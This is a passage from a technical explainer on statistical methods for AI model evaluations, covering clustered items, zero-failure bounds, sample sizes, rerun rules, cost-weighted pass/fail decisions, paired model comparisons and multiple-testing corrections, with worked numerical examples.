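All of these methods assume independent items, so their intervals are too narrow when items share a source, such as a template, a passage or a software project. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. With m items from each source and a correlation of ρ between the results of items from the same source, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

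1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective number of independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics test. Mirzadeh and colleagues built that test by making many versions of each problem from a template. One small model answered 100-problem tests drawn from different numbers of templates.

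| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With ten problems from each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every case, because its formula uses only the number of problems and their scores.

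The effect is much weaker when items from one source differ from each other. On SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects, the correlation was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Tests of agents that operate a computer have a similar structure, since tasks in the same app share menus and navigation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Wilson intervals only for repeated attempts at one task setup, and calculates the uncertainty of the whole test by resampling within each app.

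Clustered standard errors, which correct for shared sources, need enough sources to work. They estimate the variation between sources from the test's own results, and two or three sources provide very little data for that estimate. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from a resampling version of this correction contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered version of the usual interval also failed on small simulated tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did well. Qiu instead takes the correlation from earlier results on similar items, uses it to calculate the design effect, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of that effect. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for single-attempt scores on tests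 concentrated in few sources.

A large test can also have few items at the difficulty that matters. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were at least 16 hours long.

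METR fits a curve to the results on all tasks, so the shorter ones contribute to the estimate. But if a model already completes most of the shorter tasks, they add little information about where its success rate falls to one half. If a model completed three out of only five tasks, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate would run from 15% to 95%. If a safety threshold were a horizon of 24 hours, the estimate for Mythos Preview would be too uncertain to tell which side of the threshold the model is on, and more short tasks would do little to change that.

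### When nothing goes wrong

Many safety tests look for rare failures, and evaluators usually find none. The Wald interval for zero cases is 0% to 0% whether the evaluator checked five tasks or 5,000. For this reason, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents pass tasks without earning the pass, uses Wilson intervals.

A simple calculation gives an upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

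(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000.

The same equation gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 trials without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. If the evaluator decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the 5% limit requires 93 trials instead of 59.

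These figures apply to fresh, independent trials from the range of situations the claim covers. Sending one prompt 59 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only.

A similar calculation applies when some failures occur. China's standard for generative AI services lets a model refuse at most 5% of the test questions it ought to answer, so a model that refuses 15 of 300 just passes. To show with 95% confidence that its true refusal rate is below 5%, it could refuse no more than eight. A model with nine to 15 refusals therefore meets the standard without showing with that confidence that its true rate is below the limit.

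### How many items a decision needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how large it needs to be after choosing three values. The first is d, the distance from the boundary that the test should detect. The second is the significance level, the rate of false alarms the evaluator accepts, here 5% in one direction. The third is the power, the chance of a clear result when the model really is that far from the boundary, here 80%.

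With a one-sided level of 5%, a score is clearly above the boundary if it exceeds it by 1.645 standard errors. A model whose true score is exactly 1.645 standard errors above the boundary would get there only about half the time. For an 80% chance, its true score must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, so d must be about 2.49 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.49 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with p for the boundary, and solving for n gives

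n = 2.49² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a boundary of 80%, the top of this fraction is 6.2 × 0.16, which is very close to 1. The number of items is therefore about 1/d²:

| True distance from an 80% boundary | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 100 |
| 5 points | about 400 |
| 2 points | about 2,500 |

These figures are approximate because the formula uses the standard error at the boundary, even for models some way from it. A more exact version gives about 83 items for a model at 90% and 109 for one at 70%. If items share sources, the evaluator should multiply the number of items by the design effect.

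The same formula can be solved for the smallest distance from the boundary that an existing test can reliably detect. With 200 items and a boundary of 80%, that distance is about 7 points, so a model needs a true score of roughly 87% or more, or 73% or less, for a good chance of a clear result. A model with a true score of 78% would score clearly below the boundary in only about one run in six. The 45 software problems in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, with a boundary of 50%, could reliably detect only a distance of about 19 points. A model would have needed a true score of about 31% or less for a good chance of scoring clearly below that boundary.

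### When the test needs more items first

If almost every plausible score is too close to call, a rule for rerunning close results doesn't help choose which ones to rerun. The next table shows this problem for a boundary of 80%, using the two-sided 95% Wilson interval. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true score of 90%, which should pass comfortably, gets a result too close to call.

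| Items | Clear fail | Too close to call | Clear pass | Chance of no clear result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 5 | 6 to 10 | none | over 99% |
| 20 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 19 | 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 0 to 19 | 20 to 28 | 29 to 30 | 82% |
| 50 | 0 to 34 | 35 to 45 | 46 to 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 0 to 72 | 73 to 87 | 88 to 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 0 to 148 | 149 to 171 | 172 to 200 | 3% |

Even a perfect score on ten items is not a clear pass. The test must have at least 16 items for a perfect score to be a clear pass, or at least 73 if the boundary is 95%. For the 200-item test, using the Wilson interval instead of the Wald interval shifts the range of close results slightly, from 148–169 correct answers to 149–171.

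A test with an 80% boundary and fewer than about 50 items would give no clear result for most models at 90%. Rerunning the same items would not help much, so the evaluator should write more items before using the test as a gate, and can add them in stages to avoid writing more than needed. At 100 items, the test can separate models that are 10 points from the boundary, so a rerun rule applies to only a limited number of results.

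Adding test items is sometimes too expensive, for example when each item is a cyber range or a task that takes a person several days. The evaluator can then use the test for a claim that a few results can support, such as that the model has completed the task at least once, and base the pass or fail decision partly on other evidence.

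## How far from the boundary must a result lie to stand without a rerun?

A result can stand if chance is unlikely to have put it on the wrong side of the boundary. A rerun trigger is a rule for judging this, which the evaluator fixes before seeing the score. Under the simplest trigger, the evaluator reruns the evaluation whenever the confidence interval contains the boundary.

### The interval as a trigger

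With the Wilson shortcut from the 30-item example, the evaluator calculates the standard error at the boundary b and reruns if the measured score m satisfies

|m − b| ≤ z × √( b(1 − b) / n )

With 200 items and a boundary of 80%, the standard error is 2.83 points. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so the rule requires a rerun for every score within 5.5 points of the boundary, from 74.5% to 85.5%. The table gives the numbers of correct answers that trigger a rerun at other confidence levels and test sizes.

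| Confidence level | 50 items | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37 to 43 | 153 to 167 | 1,578 to 1,622 |
| 90% | 36 to 44 | 151 to 169 | 1,571 to 1,629 |
| 95% | 35 to 45 | 149 to 171 | 1,565 to 1,635 |
| 99% | 33 to 47 | 146 to 174 | 1,554 to 1,646 |

Increasing the number of test items from 200 to 2,000 narrows the 95% band from 11 points to 3.5. With 200 items, a model with a true score of 78% triggers a rerun about 90% of the time, and a model with a true score of 85% still does so about 60% of the time.

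*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, to check whether a change to a prompt or model has made them worse. Results inside the band count as inconclusive. In one example, an agent needs a success rate of 85% and succeeds in 90% of its trials. The lower end of its interval is about 79% after 50 trials, 83% after 100 and just over 85% after 200, so only the last result is a pass. The trials all repeat a single scenario, so the verdict applies only to that scenario.

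The rule also needs a default for results that are still inconclusive when the budget runs out. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a system that samples a model's answers to a question until the rate of invalid ones is clearly acceptable or clearly too high. If the budget runs out first, the system gives the user no answer.

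### Two one-sided tests

The interval trigger is equivalent to two significance tests. One checks whether a score this high would be rare for a model just below the boundary, and the other whether a score this low would be rare for a model at or above it. The evaluator reruns if both answers are no. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so each test has a significance level of 2.5%, as *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (2021) also notes.

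Running two tests doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm here, as it normally would, because the true score is on only one side of the boundary and so only one of the tests can reach a wrong conclusion. *Classification testing* (Eggers and Li, 2026) shows that a 90% interval is therefore enough to hold the false-pass and false-fail rates to 5% each. A true score exactly on the 80% boundary counts as a pass.

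Statisticians have proposed this arrangement several times. According to *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (2017), in 1960 Kaiser ran each of the two tests at half the chosen significance level, and in 2000 Jones and Tukey ran each at the full level. In *Three-Decision Methods* (2022), Rice and Krakauer present significance tests in general as a choice between "above", "below" and no decision.

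An evaluator who will accept a 5% chance of each type of error can use the 90% band, which is 151 to 169 correct answers on the 200-item test. Bhardwaj proves only that a 95% interval keeps false passes to 5% or less, but the one-sided argument lowers this limit to about 2.5%. For a model just below 80% on 200 items, the false-pass rate is about 2%.

These rates describe how the rule performs over many models, and Eggers and Li stress that the rates do not limit the probability that a particular result is wrong. Suppose every submitted model has a true score of 79.9%. About 2% will get a clear pass, and all of those passes will be false. To judge one result, the evaluator also needs some idea of which true scores were plausible before the test.

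### Where the significance level comes from

No single significance level suits every decision. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, argues that screening results by statistical significance has many problems, although p-values are not useless. For a pass-or-fail decision, evaluators can choose how far from the threshold a result must lie by weighing the harm of a wrong pass against the harm of a wrong fail.

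Let q be the probability, given the test result, that the model's true score is below the boundary. If the evaluator passes the model, the expected cost is q times the cost of a false pass. If the evaluator fails it, the expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false fail. Passing is the cheaper choice when

q × (cost of false pass) ≤ (1 − q) × (cost of false fail)

which rearranges to

q ≤ cost of false fail / (cost of false pass + cost of false fail)

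If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, the model should pass only if the probability that it falls short is at most 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for approving manufacturing capabilities. It treats the safety margins that engineers place inside a tolerance limit as rough approximations to this rule.

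The band should be lopsided when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally bad, under the formula a model needs at least a 50% probability of being good enough to pass, and the hardest decisions are close to the boundary. If a wrong pass is nine times as bad, the required probability rises to 90%, and the hardest decisions involve scores some way above the boundary.

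An evaluator who prefers significance tests can get a lopsided band by dividing the error rate unequally, as *Don't like one-sided tests?* (2016) recommends when the two directions matter differently. On the 200-item test, splitting a total of 5% into 0.5% for false passes and 4.5% for false fails moves the band from 149–171 to 151–174.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a technical report on a decision model, uses a more lopsided rule for some of its tests. A result passes only if the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but any score on the wrong side fails, however close it is. Under this rule, 156 correct answers out of 200 would fail immediately, and only scores from 160 to 171 would be inconclusive. The rule reduces reruns and keeps false passes rare, but a model with a true score of 82% would fail one run in five.

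When a safety test finds no failures, the amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that gives harmful outputs half as often. If the two are equally likely before the test and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a result with no failures must be at least 100 times as likely from the acceptable model to justify release. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe model's rate of harmful outputs is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the evaluator had good reason to think beforehand that the model was ten times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, the result would need to be only ten times as likely, which takes 458 prompts at the 1% rate.

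### The probability that the model is good enough

A confidence interval does not provide the value of q that the cost rule requires, so this calculation uses the Beta posterior. The posterior depends on a prior, which is the starting assumption about the true score. The prior used so far is uniform, meaning it treats all true scores as equally likely. For the model with 156 correct answers, this gave a 22% probability that the true score is at least 80%, so q is about 0.78.

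Suppose a false fail carries a loss of one unit and a false pass a loss of nine. Passing this model then has an expected loss of 0.78 × 9, or about 7 units, while failing it has an expected loss of 0.22, so the evaluator should fail it. With these losses, a model needs 168 correct answers, or 84%, to pass, because q is 11.7% at 167 and 8.5% at 168. With equal losses, the lowest passing score is 161. A score of 160 falls just short because the uniform prior gives some weight to much lower true scores, which pulls the estimate down slightly.

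The prior can matter a great deal. Suppose the model's predecessor took a similar 200-item test, and the evaluator adds some or all of the predecessor's answers to the uniform prior.

| Prior information | Probability of a true score of at least 80% |
|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 22% |
| Predecessor scored 85%, counted as 20 answers | 29% |
| Predecessor scored 85%, counted as 200 answers | 76% |
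| Predecessor scored 75%, counted as 200 answers | 4% |

If wrongly passing the model is as bad as wrongly failing it, the third prior would reverse the decision and pass the model. If wrongly passing it is nine times as bad, the model needs a 90% probability of truly meeting the threshold, and it fails under all four priors. More data reduces the influence of the prior. If the model scored 78% on 2,000 items, that probability would be about 1% with the uniform prior and 5% with the most favourable one in the table.

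Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested priors of this kind in a simulation. They created eight simulated models, altered each one slightly to represent an update, and used results from the originals as priors for ranking the updated versions. The update changed the ranking in about 86% of cases. Even so, a small amount of earlier data improved the rankings when there were few new trials. With 16 earlier trials per question, the prior improved rankings at first but made them worse once more new results were available. Hariri and colleagues leave it to future work to develop guidelines on how much earlier data to use. Until such guidelines exist, an evaluator should check whether the decision holds under both a uniform prior and the preferred one.

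Their main method, a general Bayesian framework for scoring language models, needs changes before it can be used with a fixed threshold. It gives every question its own uniform prior, so after one run the estimated chance of a correct answer is two thirds on each question the model got right and one third on each it got wrong. For 156 correct answers out of 200 (78%), these estimates average only 59%. If the model scored 78% over 80 runs, the estimate would be 77%. This shift towards 50% does not affect rankings, because it applies equally to all models with the same number of runs. But an evaluator who compared these estimates with an 80% boundary would fail almost any model after a single run.

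The framework's uncertainty also refers to benchmark accuracy. The 22% figure comes from one prior on the model's overall accuracy, and that prior suits generalized accuracy.

### What another run is worth

A rerun is useful only if it could change the decision. It is worth doing if it reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision by more than it costs to run.

Suppose a wrong pass and a wrong fail each cost $10,000, and the model has 156 correct answers. Without a rerun, the evaluator fails the model and has a 22% chance of being wrong, so the expected cost is about $2,200. Now suppose the evaluator can run the model on 200 fresh items and then decide on all 400 answers. With a uniform prior, the model needs at least 321 correct answers in total to pass, so it must get at least 165 of the new items right. Given the first result, the probability of this is about 14%. Averaged over all possible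 scores on the new items, the expected cost falls to about $1,750, so the rerun is worth about $470.

If a false pass costs $90,000 instead, the combined score must be at least 331, so the model must get at least 175 of the 200 new items right. The chance of that is 0.6%, and the rerun is worth only about $20.

The table gives the value of the same rerun for other first scores. A false fail costs $10,000 throughout.

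| First score | Probability that the true score is below 80% | Value of a rerun, false pass costs $10,000 | Value of a rerun, false pass costs $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 78% | $470 | $20 |
| 160 | 53% | $2,200 | $350 |
| 164 | 26% | $700 | $2,100 |
| 168 | 8% | $80 | $4,200 |
| 172 | 2% | under $10 | $470 |

Bhardwaj puts the price of one complex agent run on a frontier model at $5 to $15. At $10 an item, the 200-item rerun costs $2,000. If both kinds of error cost the same, the rerun is worth that price only when the first score is 160 or 161. If one kind costs nine times as much as the other, the rerun is worth it for scores from 164 to 169, all above the boundary. The 95% interval trigger would require a rerun at every score from 149 to 171.

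The interval trigger is less wasteful when reruns are cheap or errors are expensive. Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that price, rerunning 200 items costs $6, so even a rerun worth only $20 is worthwhile. If a false fail cost $1 million and a false pass $9 million, rerunning the model with 156 correct answers would be worth about $2,300, slightly more than the $2,000 price.

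These values assume that the fresh items already exist and that the second run is the last. A rerun on the same items would be worth less.

### When nobody knows the costs

An evaluator may object that nobody can quantify the harm from releasing an unsafe model. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) argues similarly that the losses from wrongly concluding that there is global warming are intractable because they differ from one decision to another, and that it is reasonable to minimise the false-positive rate instead.

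Choosing a fixed error rate still implies a judgement about how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. An evaluator who passes a model only if q is at most 2.5%, and otherwise fails it, is acting as if a false pass were 39 times as bad as a false fail. A developer that treats every unclear result as a fail, as a precaution, makes a similar judgement.

The evaluator can instead calculate which decisions change over a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. The paper derives the decision threshold from the relative cost of two errors and reports results for seven ratios, chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9. The next table does the same for the 200-item test, with a uniform prior and no rerun.

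| Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Highest acceptable q | Correct answers needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% | 156 |
| 1 | 50% | 161 |
| 2 | 33% | 163 |
| 4 | 20% | 166 |
| 9 | 10% | 168 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 172 |
| 100 | 1% | 174 |

A model with 156 correct answers passes only if a false fail is at least 3.5 times as bad as a false pass. For most safety tests nobody would claim that, so the evaluator can fail the model without estimating how bad either error is. A model with 172 correct answers passes unless a false pass is more than about 58 times as bad as a false fail. A score of 165 is harder to judge, because the decision changes when a false pass is about four times as bad as a false fail, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

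The total cost also depends on how people will use the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives an illustrative example with two models that flag cases for human review. A team sees a million cases a month, 1% of which are genuine, and each false alarm costs $10 and each missed case $100. The model that ranks cases better overall saves $7,031 more than the other if the team can review 20,000 cases, but $4,501 less if it can review only 5,000. The cost per error stays the same, so an evaluator who varies only the cost ratio could miss that a change in review capacity reverses the decision.

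## What changes when the boundary is another model's score, or when there are many boundaries?

A developer who replaces a model usually wants the new one to be at least as good as the old one. The boundary is then the old model's score, which has its own uncertainty. Suppose the new model gets 156 of 200 items right (78%) and the old model got 166 of the same 200 items right (83%). Whether that 5-point gap is convincing depends on which items each model got wrong.

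### Comparing two models item by item

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 4.0 points for separate standard errors of 2.9 and 2.7 points. Two equally good models would then differ by 5 points or more about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2).

The scores are not independent, because both models answered the same items. An unusually hard selection of items lowers both scores but has much less effect on the difference between them. Comparing the results item by item removes this shared noise.

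| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 148 | 18 |
| Old model wrong | 8 | 26 |

The models had the same result on 174 items, so those items don't show which model is better. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the other 26. If the models were equally good, each of those 26 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, would then be about 0.08.

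With L losses and G gains on n items, the standard error of the difference is

paired SE = √( L + G − (L − G)²/n ) / n

which is 2.5 points here instead of 4.0. Miller calls this a "free" improvement, since it requires no extra answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving on 40 comparisons between small open models. The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many items when the calculation ignored the pairing.

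Checking whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap is even less sensitive than the unpaired test. The intervals here run from about 72% to 84% and from 78% to 88%, and they would stop overlapping only if the scores were about 11 points apart. With 26 changed items, the exact paired test reaches the 5% level at a gap of 6 points.

The version of the test can also decide a close case. For the split of 18 to 8, a common approximation to McNemar's test gives p = 0.0499, just below 0.05, while the exact test, which is safer with so few changed items, gives 0.076. Kotawala found a similar case on a public leaderboard, where two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items and the approximate and exact tests gave 0.049 and 0.054. The evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

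Pairing requires the old model's result on every item, so developers should keep those records. If only the old model's total score is available, the evaluator has to use the unpaired test. A rerun on fresh items should include both models.

Questions that share a topic can still make a paired comparison look more certain than it is. Kotawala examined the top ten models on one leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question knowledge test, and asked whether the test was large enough to detect gaps of the observed size 80% of the time. It was too small for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, and for six after a correction for clustering by subject. For one of the two added gaps, which was 6.6 points, the correction raised the number of questions needed to detect it from 432 to 13,621, because most of the gap came from a few subjects.

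### Detecting a small loss of accuracy

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. A common way to do this is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. Because only a loss matters, the test is one-sided. It counts only splits between losses and gains that are at least as unfavourable to the new model as the one observed. For 18 losses and 8 gains, this halves the p-value to 0.038, so the new model would count as significantly worse at the 5% level. An evaluator who switches to the one-sided test after seeing which model did better doubles the rate of false alarms.

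The researchers tested 17 variants of four open models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 25,282 items from six benchmarks. The table shows five of the variants, with p-values calculated from all the items pooled together.

| Variant | Items whose result changed | Loss in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unchanged rerun | 1.3% | none | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | none | 0.60 |
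| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

The second and third variants changed about the same number of results, but only the third lost accuracy. In the second, 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains nearly cancelled out. A rule that flags models when more than 5% of their results change would have flagged both variants, and one that flags drops of more than 2 points would have flagged neither. The paired standard error for the third variant was 0.19 points. Treating the scores as independent would have given about 0.44 and made the loss look much less certain.

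A significant loss does not show what caused it. The 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 39 points below the original, but the loss was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the model with different software. They concluded that the first program probably had a bug.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest a way to make these comparisons with fewer questions. They ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and identified the questions whose result never changed. Dropping those questions cut the test almost in half, and the remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those whose results changed in two quantized versions. The shortened test is suitable only for comparisons, since its scores no longer measure accuracy on the full benchmark.

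### Repeated runs are not extra items

Pooling repeated runs makes a single model's score look too precise, and it also distorts McNemar's test. If each model repeats its answers in a second run on the 200 items, pooling doubles the counts to 36 losses and 16 gains, and the two-sided p-value falls from 0.08 to below 0.01. Kübler and colleagues point out that enough identical reruns can make the p-value arbitrarily small.

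They first average each model's runs on each item, so that an item still counts once. A permutation test then compares the averages by swapping them between the two models on a random subset of items, recalculating the overall difference, and repeating this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these random differences at least as large as the observed one.

They applied this to gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 24 runs on every question in two benchmarks. An unchanged rerun (p = 0.76) and a version with an 8-bit cache (p = 0.39) showed no significant loss. Limiting the model to a quarter of its usual context length lowered its score by 7 points (p = 0.00001, the smallest value that 100,000 random swaps could give).

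Repeated runs can help more in a paired comparison than in a test of one model. Pairing removes much of the noise from item difficulty, so the run-to-run noise of the two models makes up more of what is left. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, ten runs of each model instead of one reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

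### "No significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

The two-sided test found no significant difference at the 5% level between the models with 156 and 166 correct answers. That doesn't show the new model is as good, because a 200-item test would often miss a real loss of 5 points. To show that a model is no worse, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test. The evaluator sets a tolerance, the largest loss that would not matter in practice, and tests whether the data rule out a bigger one.

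The evaluator has to set the tolerance before seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying it to something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number. The evaluator then computes a confidence interval for the new model's score minus the old model's. The new model passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies below that value. If the interval contains the value, the result is inconclusive and the evaluator should rerun the evaluation. The next table applies this rule with a tolerance of 2 points.

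| 95% interval for new minus old | Significant difference? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to +0.9 | no | pass |
| −1.2 to −0.2 | yes | pass |
| −6.0 to +1.0 | no | rerun |
| −7.0 to −3.0 | yes | fail |

In the 200-item example, the interval runs from about −10 to 0. It contains −2, so the evaluator should rerun both models, preferably on fresh items.

The number of items needed depends on how often the two models' results differ. If the models are really equally good, a test with a one-sided level of 5% and a power of 80% needs

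n = 2.49² × (share of items with different results) / tolerance²

If results differ on 13% of items and the tolerance is 2 points, the comparison needs about 2,000 items. With only 200 items, the tolerance would have to be at least 6.3 points, which is probably more than most developers would accept.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used this formula to audit 16 claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. None of the claims stated a tolerance in advance or came with the item-level results needed to check one. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but their results differed on 17.7% of the problems. By the formula, checking a 2-point tolerance would have required 2,730 problems.

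Singh's figures are for equivalence, meaning that a model is neither worse nor better by more than the tolerance. The formula is right for non-inferiority, but an equivalence test has to rule out a difference in both directions, so the same number of items gives only about 60% power. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items.

A tolerance can also let small losses accumulate. If five successive releases each lose 1.5 points, they could all pass against their predecessors on a large enough test, even though the last is 7.5 points worse than the original. Also comparing each release with a fixed reference model would reveal the total loss.

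### Many gates at once

A release decision may depend on many tests. If a model has no real fault and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians use two main kinds of correction for this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests must reach p ≤ 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the limit after each significant result.

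The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and raises an alarm for the first k tests. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, Bonferroni raises one alarm, Benjamini–Hochberg raises three, and uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level raise five.

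The same calculation weakens a claim by Kübler and colleagues that their method can confidently attribute a 0.3-point drop to real damage. Their evidence is the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, whose p-value of 0.025 is the seventh smallest of the 17 pooled results. That is above the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for seventh place, which is 7 × 0.05/17, or 0.021, so the result does not pass. The six variants with smaller p-values pass easily.

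Even after the correction, some significant results are likely to be false positives. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests, of which 77 remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate. About four of those 77 could be false positives, and the procedure does not identify which ones.

### How a correction can hide a safety failure

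Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but also misses more real failures. Suppose a safety test has an 80% chance of detecting a real failure at the 5% level. If the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction across 20 such tests, that chance falls to 37%, and restoring it to 80% would take more than twice as many items. Benjamini–Hochberg may not help much, because a single real failure among 20 tests often has to meet the same p-value limit as under Bonferroni, 0.0025. In simulations by Arawjo with items scored right or wrong, Bonferroni detected a real effect 21% of the time, Holm 22% and Benjamini–Hochberg 26%.

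Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, calls a correction for multiple tests "counterproductive" when the tests serve to flag a potential risk. For AI safety tests too, it makes sense to flag results without a correction and examine each one. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, this averages about one false alarm per release, which is usually a minor problem compared with missing a real failure.

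If a model must get a clear pass at every gate, no correction for multiple gates is needed to limit false passes. A model that truly falls short at one gate can get through only if that gate gives a false pass, and adding other gates can't make this more likely. This rule does lead to more reruns and false fails. A model with a 95% chance of a clear pass at each of 20 independent gates has only a 36% chance of getting through all of them.

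A correction for multiple comparisons is appropriate when one success among many attempts is enough. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases any that passes, each version is another chance for a false pass.

Pooling several tests into one can also hide a failure. One 8-bit version of the Llama 8B model lost only 0.11 points across all six benchmarks, with a pooled p-value of 0.21, but on GPQA's science questions it lost 17 items and gained 4. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test whether the largest standardized drop on any one benchmark is bigger than chance would explain. For this model, that test gave p = 0.014. With 17 variants tested, this could still be a false alarm, but a safety evaluator would want to rerun a result like this.

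### Ranking many models while results arrive

Leaderboards combine both problems, because they compare many models and people check them before testing is finished. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate, including a correction for multiple comparisons, made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single check planned in advance, the error rates were below 4%.

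Their own method made a false claim in 1.6% of the monitored runs. After every item, it updates the evidence for each pair of models and permanently rules out any ordering of the models that the evidence strongly contradicts. It reports only what holds in all the remaining orderings. Each model's result is a set of possible ranks, such as second to fifth, and the chance that even one model's set is ever wrong is at most 5%. If a developer wants a model in the top three, first to third is a clear pass, while second to fifth means the model should be tested on more items.

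Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on past results from a public leaderboard. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it had settled 50% of the pairwise comparisons halfway through MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, and 99% by the end. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, it had settled none by the halfway point. Deciding which of all 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, because the method could stop testing most of the weaker models early.

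The 99% figure applies to benchmark accuracy, where uncertainty disappears once every question is scored. A second version of the method covers generalized accuracy, where some uncertainty remains even then. Both versions require a fixed list of models, so they do not cover a leaderboard that adds models during testing.

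## When is a fixed margin good enough?

A fixed margin replaces the confidence interval with a single number, as in the rule "rerun anything within 3 points of the boundary". If the boundary is 80%, the evaluator reruns every result from 77% to 83% and accepts the rest. The model with 156 correct answers (78%) gets a rerun, and so would a model with 166 (83%).

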